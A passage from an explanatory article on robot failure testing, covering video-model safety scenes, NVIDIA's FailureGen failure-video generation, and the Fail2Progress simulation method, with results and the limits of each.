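The researchers left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse those without running the controller. They ran the remaining scenes through the video model. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside, which could break the screen.

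When the team rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way, which is good evidence that these particular failures are real. But the study doesn't report how many scenes from unsafe videos the team rebuilt or how many of the failures recurred, so it gives no rate for spurious failures. It also doesn't mention rebuilding scenes in which the video showed safe behaviour, so it gives no rate for missed failures.

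These tests do help with harms that the specification leaves out, because the people who score the videos can see a problem with scissors and laptops without anyone having written a rule about it. This requires a person to watch every run. To save time, Choromanski and colleagues plan to replace the human scorers with a vision-language model, whose scores would then determine what counts as harm.

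A language model knows about a broader range of everyday hazards than an engineering team does, so it may well suggest combinations that the team would miss. It is less clear whether the model can suggest a hazard nobody has thought of. The filter's first condition requires a recognisable danger in the picture, which excludes the robot that trips over its own legs on an empty floor. The language model that searched for failures in the car's transmission also did best when the answer could be inferred from the signal names.

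One could test such a model by having it list a robot's possible failures, deploying the robot, and counting the failures that occurred and were on the model's list but not on the engineers' list. Choromanski and colleagues did not run this test, and their filter only chose among scenes that already existed.

### Starting from a failure that happened

A recorded failure involves no such guesswork, because it had a cause, even if nobody knows what it was. But each recording is only one case, and engineers need many similar cases to retrain or test a controller.

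Santhosh and colleagues at NVIDIA built FailureGen, which generates more cases by moving a recorded failure into new scenes. It takes the arm movements from a failed run and the opening image from a successful one, and a video world model generates a video of the arm making those movements in the new scene. In one example, a robot had dropped a reel of electronic parts outside its bin. The generated video shows a different reel in a different arrangement falling onto the table.

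The team paired 27 recorded failures with two successful scenes each and generated two videos per pair, 108 in all. They kept 75 as failure examples, of which 69 showed the intended kind of failure and six showed another kind. An automatic labelling system and human reviewers checked the videos. These checks catch videos that look wrong, but a reviewer can't tell whether the second reel would have slipped.

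FailureGen's generated clips were meant to train a detector that raises an alarm when a robot is failing, and the results look useful for that. On real recordings, a detector trained on 66 real runs plus the 75 generated clips caught 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on the real runs alone, though that gap is small enough to be chance. False alarms fell from five to none in 41 clean runs. However, the controller plays no part in the generated runs, because the arm repeats recorded movements. A video of a dropped reel therefore doesn't show that the controller would have dropped it in that scene. FailureGen also only spreads known failures to new settings. All of its industrial failures were missed pickups, slips and drops during handover, like the recordings it started from.

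Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, start from a real failure but use a physics simulator, with a search to choose the new cases. Their robot plans with a skill effect model, a neural network that predicts how objects will be arranged after an action, for example that a can will be inside a box after a push. If the cameras then show the can outside the box, the robot records a failure. It rebuilds the scene in the simulator from its camera data and repeats the action there. There are two possible results:

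- The simulated can also ends up outside the box. The simulator is right and the model's prediction was wrong, so more simulated training can help.
- The simulated can ends up inside the box. The simulator and reality disagree, and Huang and colleagues set the failure aside.

For failures of the first type, the search looks for scenes and actions where the objects stand in the same relations as just before the failure, such as one inside another, and where the model is as uncertain as possible about the result of the action. It adjusts 20 cases at once, moving each towards meeting both requirements, while a repulsion between them stops all 20 from converging on the same scene and action. The robot then trains on the simulated results.

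Huang and colleagues tested this on a table-tidying task in simulation, with 300 trials per method. The original model had trained on 40,000 simulated actions.

| What happens after the failure | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 per cent |
| 20 more training examples, not aimed at the failure | 13 per cent |
| 2,000 more training examples, not aimed at the failure | 16 per cent |
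| The robot makes a new plan | 24 per cent |
| Examples aimed at the failure, each found separately by following the gradient | 45 per cent |
| Examples aimed at the failure, found by repeated random sampling | 53 per cent |
| Fail2Progress, 20 examples | 86 per cent |

On the real robot, the method succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, with ten trials for each number of objects. The comparison with 2,000 extra examples is the most convincing part, since a hundredth as much data helped far more when a real failure guided the search.

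The search changes only the positions of the objects and the robot's actions. Friction and centre of mass are preset for each type of object, and the simulated objects are simple shapes sized to match the real ones. If the can fell because it was wet, none of the 20 cases would include a wet can. Huang and colleagues list varying friction as a next step.

Real failures that cannot be reproduced in simulation could reveal a cause missing from the simulator. Fail2Progress automatically checks whether the simulator can reproduce a real failure, but only to select the failures it can learn from. An engineer who kept the rejected failures would have a list of real events that the simulator gets wrong, and could search it for common factors, such as wet surfaces or low batteries.

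A list of failures from rebuilt scenes would contain false entries because, as Huang and colleagues warn, a poorly rebuilt scene can put a failure in the wrong group. When they added noise to the robot's measurements of its surroundings, the simulator and reality disagreed more often. Their two groups also leave out failures caused by worn parts or by people bumping into the robot.

Some missing causes, such as the real drone's upward drift, would never reach the list. To repeat a failed flight in the simulator, the engineer has to work out the gusts from the flight log, and the calculation adds the drift to every gust. The simulated drone then fails exactly as the real one did, so the engineer concludes that the simulator is fine. The gusts would average well above zero, but that wouldn't look suspicious because it is normal for a flight that ended too high.
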